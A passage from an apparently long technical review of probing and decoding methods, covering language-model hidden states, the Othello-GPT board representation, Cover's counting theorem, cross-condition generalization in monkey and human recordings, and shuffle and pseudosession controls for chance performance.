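where h is the normalized final state and each w is a word's row of weights in the unembedding. The model can judge the subject's number only along the direction w_are − w_is. A probe can learn whatever direction separates singular from plural subjects.

At step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, the probe was close to perfect on simple sentences of this kind, but the model's own readout was at chance. He and colleagues also applied the unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints to the same states, and these were at chance too. A probe on the words of the prompt alone stayed near chance, so the hidden states had gained information that this probe could not get from the wording. Later in training, the model's readout caught up with the probe on several tasks.

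He and colleagues then trained models of 31 million parameters that differed in how fast the unembedding learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between the probe and the model's output on a simpler task, predicting how common the next word would be. The gap closed by step 1,024 at normal or fourfold speed, and by step 2,048 at quarter speed. A linear probe on the final state therefore shows what *some* unembedding could read, which may be much more than the current one does.

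The difference persists at middle layers in fully trained models. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had two language models steer an agent through a grid. They used hidden states from the middle of the written reasoning to predict which of four moves a model would choose if it had to answer at that point.

| Readout | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
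| Small nonlinear network | 85.7% | 62.6% |
| Linear probe | 80.0% | 50.7% |
| Model's unembedding, after a translation to the final layer | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The linear probe recovered much of the information, but not along the directions that the model uses for the words naming the moves. The later layers may still use this information despite the unembedding's poor score, because the translation averages their effects over many texts and so leaves out much of their nonlinear processing. The nonlinear probe's advantage could come from information that the next block can read or from computation that the probe does itself.

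### Information relative to a family of decoders

Since these readers differ in what they can extract, a measure of readable information has to name its reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(T | R) be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any decoder in the family can reach when it predicts the variable T from the activity R. Let H_V(T) be the lowest loss without the activity. The *usable information* is the difference:

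I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

The family must include decoders that ignore the activity, so that usable information is never negative. If the family includes every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with errors of a fixed size, usable information amounts to the variance in T that the regression explains.

As Xu and colleagues point out, computation can increase usable information, though it cannot increase mutual information. In the two-entry cipher, the best linear classifier assigns a probability of one half every time, so its loss is 1 bit and the linearly usable information is zero. Once a feed-forward block has written the answer into a separate entry, the linearly usable information is 1 bit.

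The definition also makes more precise Zhu and Rudzicz's formula, in which a probe's loss includes the probe's own error. For any family of probes that can output the overall frequency of each label, mutual information exceeds usable information by the smallest error that a probe in the family can have. This follows from the two definitions, though neither paper states it. A curve of probe loss across layers therefore roughly shows how usable information changes.

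Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear decoders with bounded weights and data, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a related quantity that counts only the usable information the activity adds to what another variable already provides. If that variable were the token embedding, the quantity would include a hidden state's information about whether "record" is a noun, but not information that identifies "the", because the embedding already provides it.

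The definition doesn't specify which family of decoders to use. Linear decoders are the natural choice for a final hidden state, but a middle layer feeds into several kinds of component. Researchers also have to choose which variable to decode, and this choice can matter as much as the family.

### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes always got more than 20% of the squares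 wrong, while the error of a small nonlinear network fell to 1.7%. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, slightly more than the 98.7% that nonlinear probes reached with colour labels. When the researchers shifted the hidden states along the probes' directions, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

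The relabelling works because a disc's colour combines two facts. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A linear classifier cannot compute this either-or pattern, even if each fact is linearly readable by itself. A linear probe for colour can still identify empty squares, but it can only distinguish black from white at chance. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so this probe should score about 50% + 25% = 75%. This estimate is an inference, not a published result. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% at most layers, and Li and colleagues' linear probes did slightly better, at up to 79.6%. The nonlinear probe apparently achieved its higher accuracy by combining the two facts itself.

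Othello-GPT's task explains why it represents discs by owner rather than by colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the current player, not on their colour. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so the model tracks ownership without needing to work out colours. The values in the first attention block also carry information that a linear probe can read. The block's heads copy over which squares players have used, and the accuracy of a linear probe for empty squares rises from 76.8% before the block to 98.9% after it.

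A linear probe may fail because of the variable the researcher chose. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and squared distance is the more natural quantity in a network that computes gravity.

### Sequences stored by size

Relabelling does not always make information available to a simple readout. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. A GRU processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a single state vector, which has to hold the whole sequence by the end of the input. Large networks stored each position in its own set of directions. The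 smallest ones used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by magnitude, which Csordás and colleagues call "onion" representations.

Suppose a sequence is encoded as a single number by adding +1 for each A and −1 for each B, with each successive symbol multiplied by a further 0.4. The sequence A, B, B becomes 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. The first symbol always outweighs the rest put together, so a positive total means the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is B, and adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also B. But no single threshold on the original total reveals the second symbol directly. The two-symbol sequences AA, AB, BA and BB give 1.4, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.4, so the second symbol alternates between A and B as the total falls.

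A GRU removes the layers in the same way. It outputs the strongest symbol, receives that symbol as its next input, removes it from the state, and then does the same for the next symbol. Csordás and colleagues tested several decoders on the stored state. They also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs as input while repeating the sequence.

| Decoder | 64 entries, feedback | 64 entries, no feedback | 1,024 entries, feedback |
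|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| Small nonlinear network | 4% | 95% | 100% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% | 100% |
| Decoder built to peel layers | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% | 100% |

*Columns give the size of the network's state and whether the network received feedback; figures are accuracy at recovering the stored sequence.*

In the first column, the linear probe missed nearly everything that the network later used. Replacing it with a general-purpose nonlinear probe barely helped, but a decoder that followed the network's own procedure recovered almost every sequence. The second column shows that the format depended on the reader. In networks of the same size that could not rely on feedback, most of the sequence became linearly readable. The format also depended on the reader in the model of Saurez and colleagues, where a nonlinear readout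 allowed the representation to become nonlinear.

Noise would make such a code hard to use in a brain. At a factor of 0.4 per position, the ninth symbol is 0.07% as large as the first, which implies that even slight noise would obscure it unless many neurons carried copies of it. A noiseless network doesn't have this problem, and the small GRUs learned onion representations even with 16-bit numbers.

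Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, which can attend to the states of earlier tokens and so have less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Onion representations also suit only sequences that a network recalls in order or in reverse. Csordás and colleagues still suspect that similar codes could arise in large language models, which have to fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few dimensions.

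## Decoder capacity and generalization to unseen conditions

A linear decoder can be too weak to find what a network has stored, as with the onion representations, and still be strong enough to fit labels unrelated to the network. *Decoder capacity* is the number of different labellings of a set of points that a decoder can fit, and an exact formula gives this number for linear decoders.

### Counting the labellings

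Four points in a plane can be given two labels in 2⁴ = 16 ways. If no three of the points lie on a line, a straight line can separate the two labels in 14 of these labellings. When the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. This is the exclusive-or pattern, which is why a linear classifier cannot detect when exactly one of two neurons fires.

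Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out the general case. With a weighted sum and a threshold, the number of labellings of N points in d dimensions that a decoder can fit is

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The points must be in *general position*, meaning no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. Otherwise their arrangement makes no difference.

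Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Lines can separate all 8 labellings of three points. When a fourth point is added, each labelling extends in at least one way, because the new point must fall on one side of the line or the other. A labelling extends in both ways if a separating line can pass through the new point, since shifting that line slightly puts the point on either side. Lines through the fourth point can separate 6 of the 8 labellings of the other three, so the total is 8 + 6 = 14. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying geometry to the nineteenth-century mathematicians Steiner and Schläfli, who counted the regions into which planes divide space.

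The share of labellings of N points that a linear decoder can fit equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. For a Llama-3-8B hidden state, d is 4,096. With 4,097 points there are 4,096 tosses, which cannot give more than 4,096 heads, so the decoder can fit every labelling. With 8,194 points there are 8,193 tosses, which give at most 4,096 heads exactly half the time, so it can fit half the labellings. This share drops sharply around 8,194 points. At 7,800 points the decoder can fit all but about four labellings in a million, and at 8,600 it can fit only about six in a million. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear decoder at two points per adjustable weight.

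*Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) applies the same rule to many nonlinear decoders. Any family of surfaces with d free parameters has a capacity of 2d points. A quadratic decoder, which also assigns a weight to the product of every pair of entries, would have about 8.4 million weights on a 4,096-entry hidden state and a capacity of nearly 17 million points.

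### A probe trained on 300 prompts

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the hidden states of 300 prompts. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to assign binary labels to the prompts, and the probe can fit every one. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the hidden states represent the labeled property, because the probe could have done the same with random labels.

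The count puts no limit on the size of the weights. Hidden states often lie close to a much smaller subspace, so some labellings depend on tiny differences between states that a probe can detect only with very large weights. Researchers usually penalize large weights, so a real probe has less capacity than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty and on the data.

Cover also asked whether the training examples determine the label of a new one. He called a new point *ambiguous* if two boundaries fit all the training labels but put it on different sides. For a decoder with 4,096 inputs and random separable labels, every new point is ambiguous after 300 examples, and 98% are still ambiguous after 8,194. The share falls to about half after 12,300 examples and about one in nine after 41,000. He concluded that the common intuition about "a large number" of training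 examples is misleading for random labels.

Probes trained on a few hundred prompts nevertheless often do well on new ones. They can because real examples cluster by category and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the clusters, two facts that Cover deliberately left out. Held-out accuracy, unlike training accuracy, is therefore evidence about how the hidden states are arranged. The same holds for Rajalingham and colleagues' decoder for English words, which had nearly as many inputs as training strings (roughly 554) and could have fitted practically any labelling of those strings.

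### From the decoder's capacity to a property of the activity

The formula depends only on the number of points and dimensions, so it describes the decoder and not the brain. In 2013 neuroscientists adapted the count to measure neural activity. They assigned labels to experimental conditions instead of single trials, and they counted a labelling only if the decoder could reproduce it on trials it had not been trained on.

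The data came from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. A monkey saw one of four objects and then one of the remaining three, and had to remember both objects and their order. In some blocks of trials it then judged whether a test sequence matched, and in others it picked out the two objects in order from a set of three. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign them binary labels.

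The researchers estimated how many of these labellings a linear decoder could reproduce, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality of the activity. To estimate the dimensionality of a larger population, they added artificial neurons made by reusing recorded responses with the objects' identities swapped. In the delay after the second object, the dimensionality approached its maximum of 24. A simulated population in which each neuron responded to only one aspect of the task stayed below 8. Such a population has three dimensions for the first object, three for the second and one for the type of test, however many neurons it contains.

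The difference comes from *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, in which a neuron's response to a combination of task variables is not the sum of its responses to each variable. One recorded neuron, for example, responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly if the block used the recognition test. Neurons like this give the conditions a higher-dimensional arrangement than simple sums would, which makes exclusive-or groupings linearly separable.

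In the recall task, the dimensionality was close to its maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and significantly lower when they made errors. Ordinary decoding did not reveal this difference, because a decoder could identify both objects equally well on correct and error trials. The monkeys apparently still had the objects in memory when they made errors. The correlation between dimensionality and performance doesn't show that the lower dimensionality caused the errors.

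Later papers mostly use a simpler version, *shattering dimensionality*, which is the share of *balanced* groupings that a linear decoder can separate. A balanced grouping splits the conditions into equal halves, and eight conditions have 35 such groupings. Some papers instead report the decoder's mean accuracy over the balanced groupings.

Noise is essential to this measurement, which creates a problem for language models. With one prompt for each of 24 conditions, the 24 hidden states will almost certainly be separable in all 16.8 million ways, and running the prompts again gives the same states. The score would be at its maximum for practically any model. A researcher has to supply the variation that a brain supplies by itself, by writing many prompts for each condition and holding some of them out. The score then depends on how varied the prompts are. (This is an inference from the counting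 formula and the absence of noise, not a published result.)

### The square and the tetrahedron

High shattering dimensionality means that a simple readout could learn almost any grouping of the conditions, but not that the activity is organized by any of those groupings. To test for such organization, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained a decoder on some of the conditions and tested it on the others. They call its accuracy, averaged over the possible ways to choose the training conditions, *cross-condition generalization* performance. They call a variable "abstract" if this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions in activity space.

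Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, illustrate the idea with four stimuli: a circle and a triangle, each in red and in blue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three neurons respond to them. The first gives 1 for triangles and 0 for circles. The second gives 1 for blue and 0 for red. The third gives h for red triangles and blue circles and 0 for the other two stimuli, so it signals the exclusive-or of shape and colour. The four points are

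- red circle (0, 0, 0)
- red triangle (1, 0, h)
- blue circle (0, 1, h)
- blue triangle (1, 1, 0).

A decoder learns to tell circles from triangles using only red stimuli. If it puts its boundary midway between the two red points, its weights are (1, 0, h) and its threshold is (1 + h²)/2. A blue circle then gives a weighted sum of h², and a blue triangle gives 1. Both are on the correct side of the threshold when h is below 1.

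| Third neuron's response, h | Balanced groupings separable | Shape, trained on red and tested on blue | Cosine between the shape directions for red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 0% | −0.6 |

With h = 0, the points form a square. Shape and colour both generalize, but no linear decoder can read their exclusive-or. With h = 1, the points form a regular tetrahedron, in which every pair is the same distance apart. A linear decoder can then separate every grouping of the stimuli, but if it is trained to read shape from the red stimuli alone, the blue ones lie exactly on its boundary and it performs at chance on them. An ordinary test, with all four stimuli in the training set, would give 100% accuracy for shape in both cases.

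The row for h = 0.5 shows that the two properties can coexist. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of distorted squares have both. In this example, however, the two exclusive-or groups are only 0.5 apart along the third neuron's axis, so noise would blur the difference between them sooner than the difference between shapes.

The last column illustrates the idea behind their *parallelism score*, which compares the direction from circle to triangle among red stimuli with that among blue stimuli. Parallel directions usually mean good generalization, and opposite directions mean that the decoder is consistently wrong. Unlike accuracy at chance, accuracy far below 50% therefore shows that the activity has a systematic structure with the sign reversed.

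### High accuracy without generalization

Bernardi and colleagues used the method on two monkeys that had to keep track of a hidden rule. Each of four images required the monkey to release a button or keep holding it, and two of the images led to a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images at once, without a signal. The four images under two sets of rules, or contexts, made eight conditions. After seeing the change on one or more images, the monkeys responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they were not relearning each image separately.

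The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Shortly before an image appeared, a decoder identified the context from anterior cingulate activity with an accuracy of about 0.9, and cross-condition generalization was about 0.8. After an image appeared, a decoder identified the context from dorsolateral prefrontal activity with an accuracy that was also about 0.9, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. Decoding accuracy alone would not have distinguished these results. In the later period, mean accuracy over all 35 groupings was 0.88 or 0.89 in every area, so it did not show which variables mattered either.

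Bernardi and colleagues also found that cross-condition generalization for context was worse on trials where the monkeys made errors. It fell by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area, and all three drops were statistically significant. The drops in ordinary decoding were not significant, but ordinary decoding may also be worse on error trials. In the prefrontal areas it fell by 0.05 and 0.06, nearly as much as generalization did, and those estimates were about three times as uncertain.

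A simulation in the same paper is a cleaner test because we know what the network was trained to report. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. In the last hidden layer, a linear decoder could separate all 35 splits of the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, including arbitrary ones such as {1, 2, 5, 8} against the rest. Only two splits generalized across digits better than chance, the two that the network had learned to report. Decoding accuracy on unfamiliar digits therefore identified what the network had been trained to distinguish, which accuracy on familiar digits revealed almost nothing about.

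The measure can also distinguish individuals who perform equally well. Fascianelli and colleagues analysed two monkeys that were equally accurate at a task in which visual cues told them to stay with their last choice or to switch. While the cue was on the screen, one monkey's neurons represented the cue's shape in a form that generalized. Their representation of the rule did not generalize, although a decoder could still read the rule from them. The other monkey showed the reverse pattern. This led the researchers to re-examine the behaviour, and they found matching differences in reaction times that nobody had noticed.

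### Matching the test to the claim

Cross-condition generalization is one way to choose test data that differ from the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a wider range of choices, from new recordings of the same stimuli to stimuli of a different kind. A claim can extend only to the population that the test stimuli come from.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that new recordings of the same pictures remain a weak test even when there are many pictures, because a linear decoder has enough weights to overfit a large set. By the counting formula, a decoder reading 400 voxels can fit any labelling of 401 activity patterns, one per picture. If the noise is low, new recordings fall close to the old ones and the decoder labels them correctly. This test would therefore make even the retina seem to distinguish cats from dogs.

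The weakest test, which uses new recordings of the same conditions, is sometimes enough. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of decoding movements of the five fingers from motor cortex. The claim concerns only those five movements, so the decoder doesn't need to generalize to others.

| Test data | What success supports | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of the same stimuli | The activity distinguishes these particular stimuli | None, since the same text gives the same hidden state |
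| New stimuli of the same kind | The decoder works for stimuli of this kind | New sentences from the same dataset or template |
| Stimuli of a different kind | The decoder does not rely on features peculiar to the training stimuli | A new topic, format or language |

*The third column is an inference, not a published classification.*

Most probing papers that report "held-out accuracy" test on new sentences from the same dataset. If every sentence in that dataset has the same cue, the test sentences have it too. Testing on another topic or format removes the cue only if the new material lacks it, so the researcher needs to know what the two sets have in common. Cross-condition generalization makes this explicit because the experimenter chooses which variable changes between training and test.

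### Two recordings from 2026

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tracked the geometry as it changed. Two macaques saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, square or diamond. A blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so neither feature predicted the reward by itself. The animals only had to keep their eyes on the screen. They showed learning by looking away more often on trials that would bring no reward, which ended those trials. The researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex over about five weeks, starting with the first session.

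Early in learning, a linear decoder could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or. As learning progressed, accuracy for colour and for shape fell, accuracy for the exclusive-or stayed the same, and shattering dimensionality declined. A decoder for the exclusive-or, trained on some conditions and tested on others, became much more accurate. This corresponds to increasing h in the three-neuron example. Once h exceeds 1, an exclusive-or decoder trained on red generalizes to blue, while a shape decoder trained on red gives reversed answers on blue. Wójcik and colleagues saw the same reversal in a simulated population that responded strongly only to the exclusive-or.

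The exclusive-or also predicted whether the animals would get a reward, so the decoder might have been picking up their expectation of reward. To address this, Wójcik and colleagues added two new colours in the second experiment, pink and khaki, which followed the same rule as blue and green. They trained a decoder to distinguish blue from green and tested it on pink and khaki, using activity from before the shape appeared, when the animals could not yet know the outcome. Accuracy on the other pair rose during learning, but accuracy when training and testing on the same pair did not change, so the colour information was present from the start and learning aligned the codes for the two pairs.

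This is in some tension with the 2013 result, in which *lower* dimensionality went with errors. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their animals trained on one complete task from the first day, while animals in many other experiments learn tasks in pieces or switch between them, which may reward keeping more distinctions available. Either way, whether high shattering dimensionality indicates a good representation depends on the task.

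A decoder trained on one condition can do worse than chance on another, as happened with recordings from the human hippocampus. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase moving "prey" on a screen. A decoder was trained to tell whether the patient's own marker was on the left or the right. It was correct 73% of the time when applied to activity related to the position of the prey that the patient went on to catch. It was correct only 32% of the time for the prey that the patient ignored, so the code for that position runs roughly the opposite way. A decoder trained on where the patient was looking was correct 79% of the time for the patient's own marker. These positions are not independent, since people move towards what they chase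 and look at it. The researchers fitted the positions jointly to separate their effects, but acknowledge that gaze and position were closely related in this task.

### Truth on new topics, and other transfers

The geometry of the coloured shapes applies directly to probes for truth. Consider four statements: "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Spain", "Paris is not in Spain" and "Paris is not in France". Suppose a layer of a language model encodes whether the two places belong together, and whether the sentence contains "not", but has not combined the two. A linear probe trained only on sentences without "not" can score 100% by reading whether the places belong together. On sentences with "not" it would be wrong every time. Truth here is an exclusive-or of the two features, so training on both kinds of sentence would not rescue a linear probe. If the layer did encode truth itself in one consistent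 direction, a probe trained on either kind of sentence would work on the other. (The case is hypothetical.)

Some truth probes, such as those Garg examined, do transfer from number comparisons to translations, where the text-only classifier failed. This alone does not rule out a rule like the one about places that belong together, because a transfer test covers only what differs between the two sets. If neither set contains negated statements, a probe should transfer whether it tracks truth or such a rule.

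Transfer can also be partial. Saurez and colleagues' directions for countries and for emotions both transferred to descriptions with accuracy far above chance (about 20% for countries and 17% for emotions), but the emotion directions transferred much less completely.

Othello-GPT is known to encode discs by owner ("mine" or "yours") rather than by colour. A linear probe trained to predict colour only on positions where black is to move should do almost perfectly on other such positions, because "mine" always means black there. On positions where white is to move, it should call nearly every black disc white. These predictions follow from Nanda and colleagues' result with "mine" and "yours" labels. A researcher who tested the probe only on black's turns would report that the model represents colour, but testing it on white's turns, a condition absent from training, would reveal that the probe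 relies on ownership.

Unlike shattering dimensionality, cross-condition generalization is informative even without noise. Four noiseless points on a tetrahedron still generalize at chance. But the lack of noise makes lucky results more likely to look convincing. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on one topic and tests it on another, and the hidden states form four tight clusters, one each for the true and false statements on each topic. If the clusters are at unrelated random positions, both test clusters will still fall on the correct sides of the probe's boundary about a fifth of the time, giving the probe a score near 100%. This estimate assumes independent, normally distributed positions in many dimensions and is not a published result. Testing on more topics would make such luck less likely, but testing on ten thousand statements from the second topic would not, because they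 all belong to the same two clusters. Bernardi and colleagues' comparison with conditions at random positions guards against this kind of luck, and it would suit language models for the same reason.

On some tasks, a model may also rely mostly on directions shared across contexts. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for a subspace of the hidden states that stayed aligned across layers and contexts. When they enlarged it to 2,048 dimensions, the alignment across contexts weakened substantially, which suggests that the added directions carried information specific to each context. In most layers, the model performed nearly as well with only the smaller, shared subspace intact as it did unaltered, and about as well as it did with the 2,048-dimensional one.

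## Shuffling labels and shuffling trials

Bernardi and colleagues compared their generalization scores with scores for conditions placed at random positions, because a percentage alone doesn't show what score to expect by chance. The usual way to estimate chance performance is to shuffle the data and repeat the analysis, but "shuffling" can refer to several procedures, each of which removes a different relationship in the data.

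| Control | Link it breaks | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Label shuffle | Between each example's activity and its label | The activity, and how often each label occurs |
| Pseudosession | Between the activity and the variable over a whole session | The slow changes in both |
| Trial shuffle | Among neurons on the same trial | Each neuron's set of responses to each stimulus |

### The chance distribution

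Suppose a decoder correctly labels 58 of 100 held-out pictures as cats or dogs. To estimate how often it would score this well by chance, a researcher permutes the labels across the pictures, retrains the decoder, scores it against the permuted labels of the held-out pictures, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the pictures are independent and both labels are equally common, the scores centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 7% of them reach 58 or more, so the result narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level.

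A more powerful decoder has the same chance level as a linear one. A network that can memorize every training picture will fit the permuted training labels perfectly, just as a linear probe can fit any labelling of 300 prompts. But the permuted label of a held-out picture is unrelated to the picture and to the training labels, so either decoder will be right half the time on held-out pictures, whatever it predicts.

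A label shuffle therefore tests for an association between activity and variable, but does not measure decoder capacity. Accuracy on the *training* examples after a shuffle does depend on capacity, as Cover's formula describes. Measuring how much a probe can learn by itself and still get right on held-out data requires random labels that carry over from training to test, such as one fixed label per word type.

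Running the shuffle is still better than assuming that chance is 50%. If 90% of the words in a dataset are not verbs, a probe that always predicts "not a verb" scores 90%, and the shuffled scores will show this. With small datasets, chance can also fall below 50%. Suppose a decoder is tested on each of twenty pictures, ten of cats and ten of dogs, after training on the other nineteen. When the test picture is a cat, the training set has nine cats and ten dogs, so a decoder that learns only the more common label predicts "dog". When the test picture is a dog, it predicts "cat", so its accuracy is 0%.

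Picking the best of many results also raises the score expected by chance. If a researcher tests a probe on 32 layers with 100 held-out examples, and no layer contains any information about the label, the best layer's accuracy will still average about 60% if the layers' scores are independent. The shuffle accounts for this only if the researcher picks the best layer again in every repetition.

Even a result far above the shuffled scores does not show where the association comes from. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined 400 prompts that researchers had used to score probes. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were permuted. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The words that distinguished the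 classes included "choice" and "would" for one and "write" and "message" for the other, which suggests that the classes differed in prompt format. Any probe that picks up the format will beat a label shuffle by a wide margin, whether or not the model represents the concept.

### Neurons that seem to follow rewards

Permuting the labels is a fair model of chance only if every ordering of them was equally likely. In many experiments, some orderings are more likely than others because the variable changes slowly. Neural activity also changes slowly, as animals tire and electrodes shift. Two slow signals often rise and fall together for a while even if they are unrelated. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study from 2021 in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

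Suppose two unrelated signals each have a correlation of 0.95 between one trial and the next, fading steadily over longer gaps. Over 400 trials, the correlation between the signals varies by chance about as much as it would over 20 independent trials. A standard test with a nominal error rate of 5% assumes that all 400 trials are independent, so it will find a significant correlation in roughly two-thirds of such pairs.

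Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this problem undermined a well-known finding. Many researchers had reported that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent "action values", the rewards an animal expects from each of its possible actions. A standard model updates the value of the chosen action after each trial as

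Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (reward − Q(old)),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, each reward moves the value only a tenth of the way, so action values change slowly.

They simulated a learner that chose between two actions over four blocks of trials. The chance of a reward for one action was, for example, 0.1 in one block and 0.9 in another. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates followed one of the two action values, and applied the usual test, which classifies a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing rate is significantly related to exactly one value. The test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons. Next they simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had no connection to the task. The test also classified 42% of these as action-value neurons, although it should have classified slightly less than 10% that way.

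Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also matched the simulated learner's action values to recordings of real neurons from unrelated experiments. The test selected 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats. Longer experiments do not solve the problem, and doubling the number of blocks left false positives as common as before. More trials lower the threshold for significance because the test treats each trial as new evidence, but a drifting neuron doesn't provide new evidence at that rate.

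Their remedy was to compare how strongly each neuron's activity was related to the action values from its own session and to those from other sessions. For a drifting neuron, the two relations should be about equally strong. This test identified 29% of the simulated action-value neurons and misclassified only about 10% of the drifting ones, the rate expected by chance. In earlier recordings from rats' basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the standard method classified 32% of neurons as action-value neurons, while this test classified 3.6%.

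In reply, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed their own recordings in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. Under the same test, significantly more neurons than expected by chance still encoded action values in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum. They also pointed out that the test may be too strict. In their experiments, the better option always switched sides between blocks of about 40 trials. Action values in different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposition, so a real action-value neuron could also seem related to the values from another session.

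The two papers analysed different recordings, so both could be right about their own data. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also objected that a neuron that seems to encode an action's value might instead encode the probability of choosing that action, which correlates with its value. Neither a label shuffle nor a session-based test can distinguish these possibilities. Doing so requires an experiment in which value and choice probability differ.

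### Sessions that never happened

If the experimenter generated the variable at random, generating new sequences with the same random procedure is better than borrowing sequences from other sessions. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several methods on simulated drifting signals and found that this "pseudosession" method performed best.

Two studies of the same large set of recordings show what this involves. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The two sides were equally likely for the first 90 trials. After that, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the more likely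 side switched without a signal. Sessions averaged 645 trials and blocks averaged 51, so a typical session had only about eleven such blocks.

Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for the brain regions that encode the animal's expectation about the side. From the patterns shown so far, they calculated the probability that an ideal observer would give to the right side on the next trial. They decoded this probability from activity recorded just before each pattern appeared. Their test then had four steps:

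1. Decode the real probabilities with a linear decoder on held-out trials. For 160 neurons in one session, from a region of the orbitofrontal cortex, this gave an R² of 0.35, meaning that the decoder explained 35% of the variance.
2. Generate 1,000 pseudosessions, each with new blocks and patterns drawn by the rules of the real experiment, and calculate the ideal observer's probabilities for each.
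3. Decode each of these 1,000 sequences from the *real* activity. The mouse never saw them, so any success comes from slow changes that happen to line up.
4. Call the real result significant if it exceeds 95% of the pseudosession results, and subtract their median from it. In this example the corrected R² was 0.28, so the median was 0.07.

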